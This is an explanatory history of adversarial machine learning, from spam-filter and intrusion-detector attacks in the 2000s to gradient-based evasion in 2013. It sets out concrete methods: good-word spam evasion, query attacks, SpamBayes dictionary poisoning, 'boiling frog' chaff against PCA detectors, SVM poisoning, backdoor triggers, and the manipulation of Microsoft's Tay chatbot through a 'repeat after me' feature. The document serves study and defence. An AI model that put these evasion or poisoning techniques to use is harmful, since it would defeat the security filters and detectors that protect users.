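# Adversarial machine learning: how the field began, why it concentrated on images, and when recommender and graph models came under study

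## What counts as an attack on a machine learning model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learned models and of defences against them. It took shape in the 2000s around spam filters and intrusion detectors, which exist to stop opponents, and later spread to image classifiers, recommender systems and models of networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) called it an emerging field with two tasks: designing learning algorithms that resist sophisticated attackers, and working out what such attackers can and cannot do. Generative adversarial networks are a separate topic, despite the similar name. In those, an engineer trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce synthetic data and the other to distinguish it from real data, and there is no outside attacker trying to make the system fail.

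### How a classifier learns

Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take a description of an object and return one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. The description is a list of numbers called features. These could be counts of particular words in an email or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. An engineer chooses the general form of the function but leaves some of its numbers, called parameters, open. A training algorithm then sets the parameters using training data, which consists of examples that already have the right labels.

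A toy spam filter might have four features, the counts of the words "lottery", "winner", "meeting" and "agenda", with learned weights of +3, +2, −2 and −1. The filter multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds 1. A message containing "lottery" and "winner" once each scores 5 and goes to the spam folder.

To arrive at such weights, the training algorithm needs a measure of how wrong the current ones are. That measure is the loss, which is small when the model's output agrees with the right label and grows as the two diverge. With n training examples, where example i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ, training looks for the parameters w that minimise the average loss

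(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ; w) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss on a single example. Engineers usually add a penalty that discourages needlessly complicated solutions. The search relies on the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

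An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input, holding the parameters fixed and computing how the output would change if each feature changed slightly. For the toy filter, these rates of change are the weights, so removing one "lottery" lowers the score by 3 points and adding one "meeting" lowers it by 2. If a spammer writes "l0ttery" instead, the filter has no weight for that word, and the score drops to 2. Adding one "meeting" brings it to 0, and the message reaches the inbox with its meaning intact.

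### The assumption an opponent breaks

Engineers judge a model by its accuracy on test data that they kept out of training. That accuracy predicts later performance only if later inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Huang and colleagues reported substantial evidence that attackers frequently try to break this assumption and others, such as the assumption that examples are independent of one another. For example, the spammer misspelt "lottery" because of the filter, so the distribution of inputs now depends on the model.

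Ordinary testing estimates the expected loss, E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. Write Φ(x) for the set of altered versions of x that an attacker is able to produce. The quantity that matters under attack is then

E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in Φ(x) ]

which is the loss on the worst permitted version of each input. This is also the cleanest way to tell an attack from random noise. Noise picks an altered version blindly. If one alteration in a million causes an error, noise will hit on it about once in a million tries, whereas an attacker who has found it can use it every time. A model can hold up very well under noise and still fail under attack.

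Drift is harder to distinguish from an attack, because it also changes the data distribution. Accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a company that never mentioned lotteries starts selling lottery software. But nobody intended the drop, and nobody will adapt to defeat the fix. Retraining on fresh data is the standard remedy for drift, but it gives an attacker an opening, since the attacker may have written some of that data.

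*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the field by attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems. It excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without any adversary. It also leaves attacks on the surrounding platform, such as breaking into the server that hosts a model, to traditional cybersecurity. The boundary is not entirely clear, since the taxonomy does include an attacker who tampers with the source code of the learning algorithm, for instance its random number generator.

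A security failure is an error that someone causes for gain. It counts as an attack on a model when the error depends on what the model has learned or will learn from data. The gain can be money, a rival's loss or the amusement of a crowd. Most published attacks come from researchers who gain nothing from the error itself but act in place of someone who would. Biggio and Roli (2017) defend this practice in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field's first decade and more. They argue that designers who only react to attacks already seen cannot prevent new ones, and so should simulate the attacker before the system goes into use.

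### The threat model

Simulating an attacker requires a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A claim that a machine learning model is secure means little without one. Most current threat models derive from a taxonomy that Marco Barreno and colleagues published in 2006.

An attacker usually aims to violate a system's integrity, availability or privacy. In an integrity attack, something harmful passes as harmless while the system works normally for everyone else. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, typically by causing so many errors that they give up on it. The motive for an availability attack is less obvious, but Huang and colleagues suggest two in the case of a spam filter. A user whose filter keeps blocking real mail will probably switch it off and then see the spammer's advertisements, and an unscrupulous business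 might want a competitor's filter to block orders from customers. Privacy attacks extract confidential information. They fit the definition above less well, because a model can reveal such information even when every label it returns is correct.

Goals also differ in breadth. An attacker may care about one particular email or about any spam at all. When there are more than two labels, the attacker may also want to force one particular wrong label or accept any wrong label. Biggio and Roli complain that "targeted" has been used confusingly for both kinds of narrow goal. It generally means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives in work on images, and that the attacker has particular victims in mind in work on poisoning.

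Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know about a model: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm (with the objective it minimises) and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. This is rarely realistic, but it tests the model against the worst case, and a model that fails the test may still withstand a weaker attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, either labels alone or labels with confidence scores. Anything in between is a gray-box attack. A common gray-box attacker knows the features and the type of model but not the training data or the parameters.

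Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attackers as having minimal knowledge and sometimes none. Biggio and Roli object to the idea of zero knowledge and give a persuasive example. Some malware detectors run a program and record its behaviour. An attacker who pads the malware with code that never executes will change nothing such a detector measures, however many queries the attacker sends. To succeed, the attacker needs some idea of what kind of features the system uses. Anyone attacking an image classifier already knows this, because the features are the pixels.

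An attacker's capability is what they can influence and how much. The main division is between attackers who can influence the training data and those who can alter only the inputs at the time of use; Huang and colleagues call their attacks causative and exploratory, respectively. Some attackers can submit training examples but cannot choose the labels, as when outsiders upload files to a malware-scanning service and antivirus engines label them. The task also limits what attackers can change, since altered malware must still run and do its damage, and altered spam must still advertise its product.

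### Evasion, poisoning and transfer

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use, without changing the trained model, so that the model gets it wrong. In the notation above, the attacker looks for an x′ in Φ(x) that the model mislabels, often the one closest to x. A white-box attacker can guide this search with the gradient with respect to the input, as the spammer did with the four weights.

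A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the model trained on it fails in the way the attacker wants. This is harder to compute than an evasion attack because it nests one optimisation inside another. The attacker searches for the best set of poisoned examples, but testing each candidate set requires training the model again to minimise its loss on the contaminated data. Many attackers skip this optimisation and submit examples with false labels, which works but can require corrupting a large share of the training set.

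A backdoor attack requires the attacker to control some of the training data and some of the inputs the model receives after training. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally until the attacker shows it a new image with the same pattern, which it then assigns the chosen label.

An attacker who cannot inspect a model can still attack it through a surrogate, a stand-in model whose parameters the attacker can see. The attacker collects data of a similar kind to the target's, obtains labels for it (often by querying the target) and trains the surrogate on it. The attacker then builds a white-box attack on the surrogate and uses the result against the target. Attacks built on one model tend to work on others, though not always, and this tendency is called transfer. Vassilev and colleagues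 credit Demontis and colleagues with identifying two main influences on transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Researchers have used the surrogate method outside the laboratory to evade Proofpoint's commercial email protection, by training a copy of its model and studying the copy.

Other attacks include model extraction, which uses queries to recover a model's parameters or build a working equivalent, often to prepare for another attack. Privacy attacks try to reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a certain patient's record.

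### Four hard cases

The standard example of evasion is a spammer who misspells a word. The spammer has an integrity goal and controls only their own message. Whether this is an attack on a *model* depends on the filter. Biggio and Roli note that spammers used misspellings against both hand-written rules and learned text classifiers. If a programmer typed in a list of forbidden words, the spammer's trick and motive are the same, but no learned model has failed. An attack on a model can also be crude. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

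A sticker on a road sign is an attack on an image classifier if someone put it there to make the classifier err. Eykholt and colleagues did this with black and white stickers, an example of evasion carried out in the physical world. If a band put up the same sticker to advertise a concert, it would be noise, even if it caused the same error. Painting a stop sign to look like a convincing yield sign is vandalism rather than an attack on the model, because a classifier that returns "yield" has read the sign as any driver would. The definition therefore needs a standard for the right answer that is independent of the model, and for images that standard is usually a person's judgment.

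Whether buying fake reviews counts as an attack on a machine learning model depends on how the site uses them. If the site trains a recommender system on customers' ratings, the bought ratings enter the training data and change what the system recommends to other people. This is a poisoning attack, even if the shopkeeper who bought them knows little about machine learning. If the site only displays the reviews under an average star rating, there is no model to attack, and the shop is deceiving readers directly. If the site runs a learned detector of fake reviews, wording them to get past it is an evasion attack. A single purchase can poison a recommender, evade a detector and deceive readers at the same time.

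Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a 19-year-old, and withdrew it after about 16 hours because it was posting racist abuse. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a post on the message board 4chan had urged users to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Vassilev and colleagues call the episode the first real-world example of a poisoning attack because Tay updated in real time from its conversations. Microsoft also linked Tay's responses to its learning in its first statement, which Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

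Davi Ottenheimer disputed this within days in *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. Tay had a function that repeated whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Ottenheimer went through tens of thousands of Tay's messages and found that the offensive ones were almost always users' own words repeated back, which users then captured in screenshots without the prompt. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, traced the function to AIML, a format for hand-written chatbot rules that was already in use in the 1990s. Thomas blamed poor quality control for the failure to remove the rule before release. Microsoft never made public how the function worked, so the link to AIML remains an outsider's inference.

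If Tay's offensive posts were all echoes of what users typed, Tay was not poisoned, because a bot can repeat a sentence without learning anything or changing its parameters. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* took the opposite view, that Tay learned from users' invective until it produced such language unprompted. But the exchange the article describes in most detail fits Ottenheimer's reading better. A user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, Tay declined, and the user got the remark only by switching to "repeat after me".

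Some of Tay's replies did not simply repeat what users told it to say. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that it was made up. That reply does not establish poisoning, because Microsoft had said that it drew Tay's responses from public data, which could have contained the answer from the start. Showing poisoning would require asking the bot the same neutral questions before and after the abuse and finding that its answers had changed. Nobody has published such a comparison. The public record supports a deliberate attack on a product, mostly through a badly chosen feature, with poisoning of the model possible but unproven.

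Vassilev and colleagues list two other incidents that fit the definition more clearly. At about the same time as Tay, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, someone submitted many similar versions of one family of ransomware and caused the service to misclassify that family. Both systems were repeatedly retrained on data from strangers, and both attacks were meant to make them misclassify later inputs.

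## Attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, 2004 to 2012

Researchers first studied attacks on learned models in systems that already faced attackers, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. Two earlier results, one from learning theory and one from biometrics, anticipated parts of this work.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Michael Kearns and Ming Li bounded the error that an adversary can cause by choosing a fraction β of the training examples. To illustrate the argument, suppose two candidate rules for recognising spam agree on everything except one kind of email, which makes up a share ε of all mail. Correctly labelled examples of that kind then make up a share (1 − β)ε of the training data. The adversary can use its whole share β for emails of the same kind with the opposite label. If β = (1 − β)ε, both labels appear equally often, and a learning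 algorithm can only guess which rule is right. A wrong guess gives an error rate of ε = β/(1 − β), so no algorithm can guarantee a lower one. When the adversary controls 1% of the data, this limit is about 1%. Some classifiers of the 2000s turned out to do much worse.

Biggio and Roli credit Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues with showing in 2002 that fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials could mislead identity recognition systems. This attack exploits little that such a system has learned from data, since a good copy of a finger is hard to tell from the real one. A spammer, by contrast, must write a message that a person still reads as an advertisement but the filter scores as ordinary mail.

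### Adding good words

A simple spam filter might assign weights of +1 to "buy", +5 to "pills", −2 to "conference" and −3 to "meeting", and block any message whose words have a total weight above 5. "Buy pills" scores 6, so the filter blocks it. Adding "conference" lowers the score to 4 and the message passes, although any reader can still see that it is advertising pills.

The standard spam filter of the time, naive Bayes, learns weights like these by counting. The weight of a word is

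log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

which is negative for words that turn up mostly in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it treats the words of a message as independent of one another once the class is fixed. This is also its weakness, because "conference" earns the same discount next to "pills" as it would in a real invitation.

In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) reported that spammers were already adding words common in legitimate mail and using fewer words common in spam, though his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He had argued in late 2002 that this trick would have little success, because the words that really help a message get through are the names of a recipient's friends and the vocabulary of the recipient's job, which differ from person to person and which a spammer has no way to find out.

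John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, tested whether added words could get spam past a Bayesian filter at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the experiments. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then gave the spammer feedback. Each copy carried a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender when a message has arrived, and he trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in the copies that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. He judged the attack impractical because a mail program that refuses to load remote images defeats it.

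Graham's argument had a weakness. In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a Python mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that around 40% of the uncommon words near his email address on the web were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). Spammers who harvest addresses from web pages already encounter these words.

Companies disagreed about how serious these attacks were, and Graham-Cumming noticed that each company's view favored its own product. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, claimed that added words defeat Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed they have little effect. The published evidence was mixed. In 2004, Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu found that adding 50 common English words would get a message past the open-source filter SpamBayes but had no effect on another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test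 emails had almost no header information, which most real filters rely on heavily.

Practitioners called these tricks "Bayesian poisoning". Most of them are evasion in the terms used here, because the spammer changes a message to get that message delivered and does not alter the filter.

### The contest as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam that gets through and loses some for each change made to it. The filter's owner gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, with a far larger loss for blocking a legitimate email than for letting a spam through.

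The gap, written gap(x), is the amount by which the score of a message x exceeds the threshold. The spammer looks for the changes to x with the lowest total cost that reduce the score by at least gap(x). For "buy pills" in the filter above, the gap is 1. Deleting "pills" would remove 5 points but would also remove the product, so the spammer should assign that change a very high cost. Adding "conference" removes 2 points and takes only one extra word. If the lowest-cost disguise costs more than a delivered spam is worth, the spammer sends the message unchanged. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues could approximate it as closely as they liked by rounding the weights and applying dynamic programming.

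The filter's owner can work out the same disguises. An ordinary filter estimates how often spammers send a message x′ from past spam, where padded messages are rare. The adjusted filter replaces that estimate with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

so "buy pills conference" inherits the probability of "buy pills". A message that the spammer would leave alone keeps its own probability.

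They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spams. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one had blocked two. The attack helped the adjusted filter because spammers now rarely sent undisguised spam, so a borderline message without padding was more likely to be legitimate. Synonyms were harder for the adjusted filter. When the spammer could only swap words for others of similar meaning, it missed 164 spams and the ordinary filter missed 408.

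The assumptions explain much of why the filter went from missing every spam to missing only 93. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the filter's exact weights, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The spammer also assumes the filter has not been adjusted, and so makes exactly the changes that the adjustment reverses.

Dalvi and colleagues briefly examined what happens when spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers add the words that best indicate legitimate mail, so the retrained filter stops treating those words as good. The spammers drop them in the next round, the filter goes back to treating them as good, and the cycle repeats. A stable pair of strategies (a Nash equilibrium) exists in a simplified version where every permitted change carries the same penalty,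 but computing one is generally infeasible because the number of possible classifiers is doubly exponential in the number of features.

### Finding a cheap evasion by sending test messages

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. The attacker has only one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and a test account to which the attacker can send any message and see whether it arrives. The attacker wants to get an ideal spam message past the filter with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages this takes, and counted an attack as efficient if that number grows at most polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

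If a linear classifier's features can take any numerical value, an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the lowest-cost evasion. The attacker finds a message right at the boundary, then varies one feature at a time and measures how far it must move before the label flips, which gives the features' relative weights. Because cost and score are both linear, the best plan is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

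Words are harder to work with because each is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete. But the attacker can succeed without knowing this. If every change counts equally, an efficient method always finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the message that passes the filter and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal spam. It then tries to undo each change, or to replace two changes with one, and keeps any result that still passes.

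Suppose the ideal spam for the four-word filter is "buy pills" and the passing message is "conference meeting". Turning one into the other takes four changes, two words added and two removed. The attacker adds "pills" to the passing message, which then scores 0 and passes. Adding "buy" raises the score to 1, which also passes. Removing "conference" raises it to 3, which still passes, but removing "meeting" too raises it to 6, and the filter blocks the message. After these four tests the attacker has "buy pills meeting", one change away from the ideal, without learning any of the filter's weights.

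The factor of two comes from the swaps. Suppose the method stopped at a message with more than twice as many changes as the best one. The best message's most helpful change would then do more than the current message's two least helpful changes combined. Swapping it in for those two would have worked, so the method could not have stopped there.

Lowd and Meek ran the attack on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had labelled by hand. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which has the same form of weights and threshold but sets the weights to predict the labels as well as possible. Using a 23,000-word dictionary, the attack changed a median of 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. Half of the attacks came within 17% of the optimum, and the worst was 50% above it. The attack needed many test messages,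 with medians of 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. The attack failed to start in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, because swapping words in the body never flipped the label.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result from linear classifiers to any classifier in which one of the two classes occupies a convex region. The attacker still did not need to reconstruct the boundary.

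A list of words that works for millions of messages is more useful to a spammer than a way to optimise one message. Lowd and Meek studied such lists in a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using the same data. They measured how many added words would get the median blocked spam past each filter.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
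|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common words from news articles or conversation typically helped only when a spammer added a thousand or more to a message. The attack in the table's first row used words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam, which a spammer can find using public collections of text. Reuters news articles were the best source of these words against naive Bayes filters (112 words needed) but the worst against maximum entropy filters (735 needed).

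The maximum entropy filter was an early case of a more accurate model being easier to attack. It let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but an attacker who could send test messages needed far fewer good words to defeat it. The filter put more extreme weights on some words, which helps accuracy but also gives an attacker stronger words to find. When Lowd and Meek trained it with a heavier penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words.

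Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Good-word lists cut the amount of spam the original filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included spam with good words added, both filters did about as well as before the attack. But the simulated spammer did not then look for new words, so the experiment covered only one round of the game between spammer and filter, which had not settled in the work of Dalvi and colleagues. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they were assuming, and hoping, that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

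Real spammers also used a tactic that none of these models allowed. The theory of the time took the features as given and dealt with how an attacker might change their values, but spammers found a way to avoid those features altogether. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where word-based filters could not detect it. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the images with noise much like that in the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

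### Corrupting the training data

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published in 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley classified attacks by whether they target training or later inputs, integrity or availability, and particular victims or any victim. The tricks spammers were known to use were almost all attacks on integrity after training. Huang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the taxonomy, write that it motivated their own attacks on spam filters, which targeted training and availability instead.

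Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Henry Stern and colleagues put common English words into the spam used to train a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming tried a different method, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The random words inflated the count of spam words, which lowered the spam probability of every real spam word. The method worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to deliver 101 spams.

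Researchers had also attacked intrusion detectors. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked Autograph, a system that derives blocking rules from the traffic of suspicious machines. Their machine scanned the network so that Autograph would mark it as infected, then sent packets resembling legitimate requests. Autograph derived rules from these packets that blocked the real requests. James Newsome and colleagues fooled Polygraph, which learns signatures for malware that keeps changing its form. They put spurious features into the early samples, then left those features out once the signature required them.

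The nested optimisation that a poisoning attacker faces can be written as

maximise L(D_val; w*) over D_c, where w* minimises L(D ∪ D_c; w) over w

Here D is the clean training data, D_c the attacker's additions, and L the loss. D_val is a set of examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker solves the outer maximisation, and the inner minimisation is the victim's ordinary training. How hard the problem is to solve in practice depends on how the victim's model learns.

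### SpamBayes

The spam filter SpamBayes learns by counting, which makes it easy to attack. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues chose it for *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) because it relied purely on machine learning and had over 700,000 downloads. They let the attacker write the bodies of some emails but not the headers, and assumed that the victim would correctly label all of those emails as spam, so the attack required no false labels.

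For each word w, SpamBayes computes a raw score

P_S(w) = s(w) / [ s(w) + h(w) ]

where s(w) is the share of the spam emails in training that contain w, and h(w) is the same share for legitimate emails. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and that "invoice" appears in ten legitimate emails and no spam. Its score is 0. If the attacker now sends 100 spam emails containing the word, the score rises to about 0.91. A word that appears in 500 legitimate emails would rise only to about 0.16. Rare words are therefore the easiest to corrupt, though each is also less likely to turn up in the victim's next email.

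In SpamBayes, raising one word's spam score does not change another's, and a message's overall score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. The best attack email therefore contains every word the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an internet discussion network. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails containing the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

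This is far above the unavoidable error of about 1% that Kearns and Li's argument gives for the same level of control. The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because the attack emails are enormous. When emails with the Usenet list made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An administrator who looked at message sizes would almost certainly notice them.

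A more discreet attacker might want to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In this "focused" attack, the spam contains only words that the attacker expects in the target. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets, although the experiment had only 20 targets.

The best defence in the tests measured each new email's effect before accepting it for training. It trained small filters with and without the email and compared their results on 50 other messages. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cutoff removed all of the attack emails and nothing else. The defence failed against focused attacks, which are aimed only at an email that has not arrived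 yet. A second defence, resetting the thresholds after each training run, kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but moved almost all spam into the "unsure" category.

### Network traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, used poisoning for the opposite purpose, to let an attack through. Their target was a detector that watches the traffic volumes on all the links of an internet provider's backbone. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the volumes normally vary the most. If the columns of P are those directions and y is the current traffic, measured from its average, the detector raises an alarm when

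‖y − PPᵀy‖²

is too large, that is, when too much of the traffic falls outside the normal pattern. A flood of requests meant to knock a server offline would usually do this.

PCA chooses its directions by variance alone. While the detector is collecting training data, the attacker therefore adds traffic of varying volume, called chaff, along the route of the planned flood. This raises the variance along that route and tilts the learned directions towards it. When the flood comes, much of it lies within what the detector now treats as normal.

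Adding enough chaff in one training period might attract attention. But the detector is retrained regularly, so the attacker can begin with very little and add more each week, which the researchers named "boiling frog" poisoning. Huang and colleagues report results for weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to have the same effect but were stealthier. The attack exploits retraining, which had helped the spam filters recover from good words. Rubinstein and colleagues also built a defence, which replaced PCA with a method less affected by a minority of extreme measurements.

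### Support vector machines

Neither attack required heavy computation, because new data changes word counts and variances in obvious ways. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presented an attack on a classifier for which the effect of one new example is much less obvious. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, subject to a penalty for examples inside the margin or on the wrong side. Moving one training example can shift the whole boundary or leave it unchanged.

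Their attacker adds a single example with features x_c and a fixed label, and tries to maximise

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

over a validation set, where f is the SVM trained with the extra example included and the labels yₖ are +1 or −1. This is the nested problem again, with f depending on x_c through training. To avoid retraining the SVM for every possible x_c, they used the conditions that any optimal SVM solution must satisfy. Each training example lies exactly on the margin, violates it, or sits safely beyond it. As long as no example moves from one of these groups to another, a small change in x_c shifts the solution smoothly, and the conditions reduce to linear equations that give the rate of the shift. From this the attacker gets the gradient of L and knows in which direction to move x_c. The attack takes a small step, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising.

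They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images for each pair. The attack started with an image of one digit labelled as the other and gradually altered its pixels. In the runs they present, adding one poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The randomly chosen, mislabelled starting image did much less harm before its pixels were altered, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. The alterations also made some visual sense, as the bottom of the 7 straightened to look more like a 1.

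These conditions favored the attacker, who knew all the training data and could choose the label. With only 100 training images, the results also varied a lot from run to run. Biggio and colleagues conceded that full knowledge of the data is generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use a similar data set of their own. The demonstration that an attacker can follow a gradient through the victim's training mattered more for later research. In 2013 Biggio and others also used gradients to evade malware detectors.

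### A name and a community

Dalvi and colleagues had earlier called the subject adversarial classification, and Lowd and Meek had called it adversarial learning. J. D. Tygar of Berkeley gave an invited talk on "adversarial machine learning" at a 2010 workshop, and Huang and colleagues expanded it into a 2011 article with that title. The article added privacy to the harms in Barreno's taxonomy and recast the taxonomy as a game. The defender first picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker then picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting later inputs. If the attacker can only evade the trained model, the first procedure leaves the training data unchanged.

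Biggio and Roli list the gatherings at which this community formed:

- a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, followed by a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*
- the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), where Tygar spoke and which reached its tenth edition in 2017
- a 2013 workshop at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, on machine learning methods for computer security

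Biggio and Roli use the list to argue that the field was well established by 2014, when the vulnerability of deep networks became widely known. Many later papers on images implicitly treat that year as the field's start, but Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, with the work of Dalvi and colleagues. The record supports their objection to 2014, since formal models of the attacker, query attacks and gradient-based poisoning all came earlier. However, 2004 is harder to defend as a strict starting point, because Kearns and Li had analysed malicious training data more than a decade before, and researchers had been studying fake ratings in recommender systems since 2002.

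## The discovery that deep image classifiers can be fooled, 2013 to 2017

In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to make trained classifiers fail. One worked in computer security and wanted to know whether a malware detector would withstand a capable attacker. The other wanted to understand what image-recognition networks learn, and had no attacker in mind. Their methods were similar, but the image result attracted far more attention because people could not tell the altered photographs from the originals.

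### An attack on PDF malware detectors

Spam research had shown that linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, are easy to evade. By 2013 the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be safer was becoming popular. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had tried to evade their own learned detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the nonlinear transformation inside the classifier hid the features an attacker would need to change.

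Biggio and Roli suspected that the attack was too weak, since it suited linear classifiers and nobody had tailored it to nonlinear ones. The gradient of a classifier's score shows which features matter most at any point, even when the boundary is curved. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used this gradient to build an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Their co-authors included Šrndić and Laskov, whose own conjecture the paper helped to refute.

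Suppose the detector flags a file with features x when its score g(x) is at least zero. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The attacker computes the gradient of g, moves x a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and returns to the edge of the permitted region if the step went over budget. The attacker repeats this until the score stops falling.

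The features were counts of about 100 keywords that mark the objects inside a PDF file. Deleting an object can corrupt the file but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The number of keywords added was d. Each classifier learned from 500 files, with a threshold that flagged 0.5% of legitimate ones. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. The version with a curved boundary took somewhat more keywords to evade, but it failed too.

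A small neural network seemed much more resistant, but a good part of that resistance came from a poor search. The network's score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost at once. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, which gave the search a direction to follow, and far more attacks succeeded.

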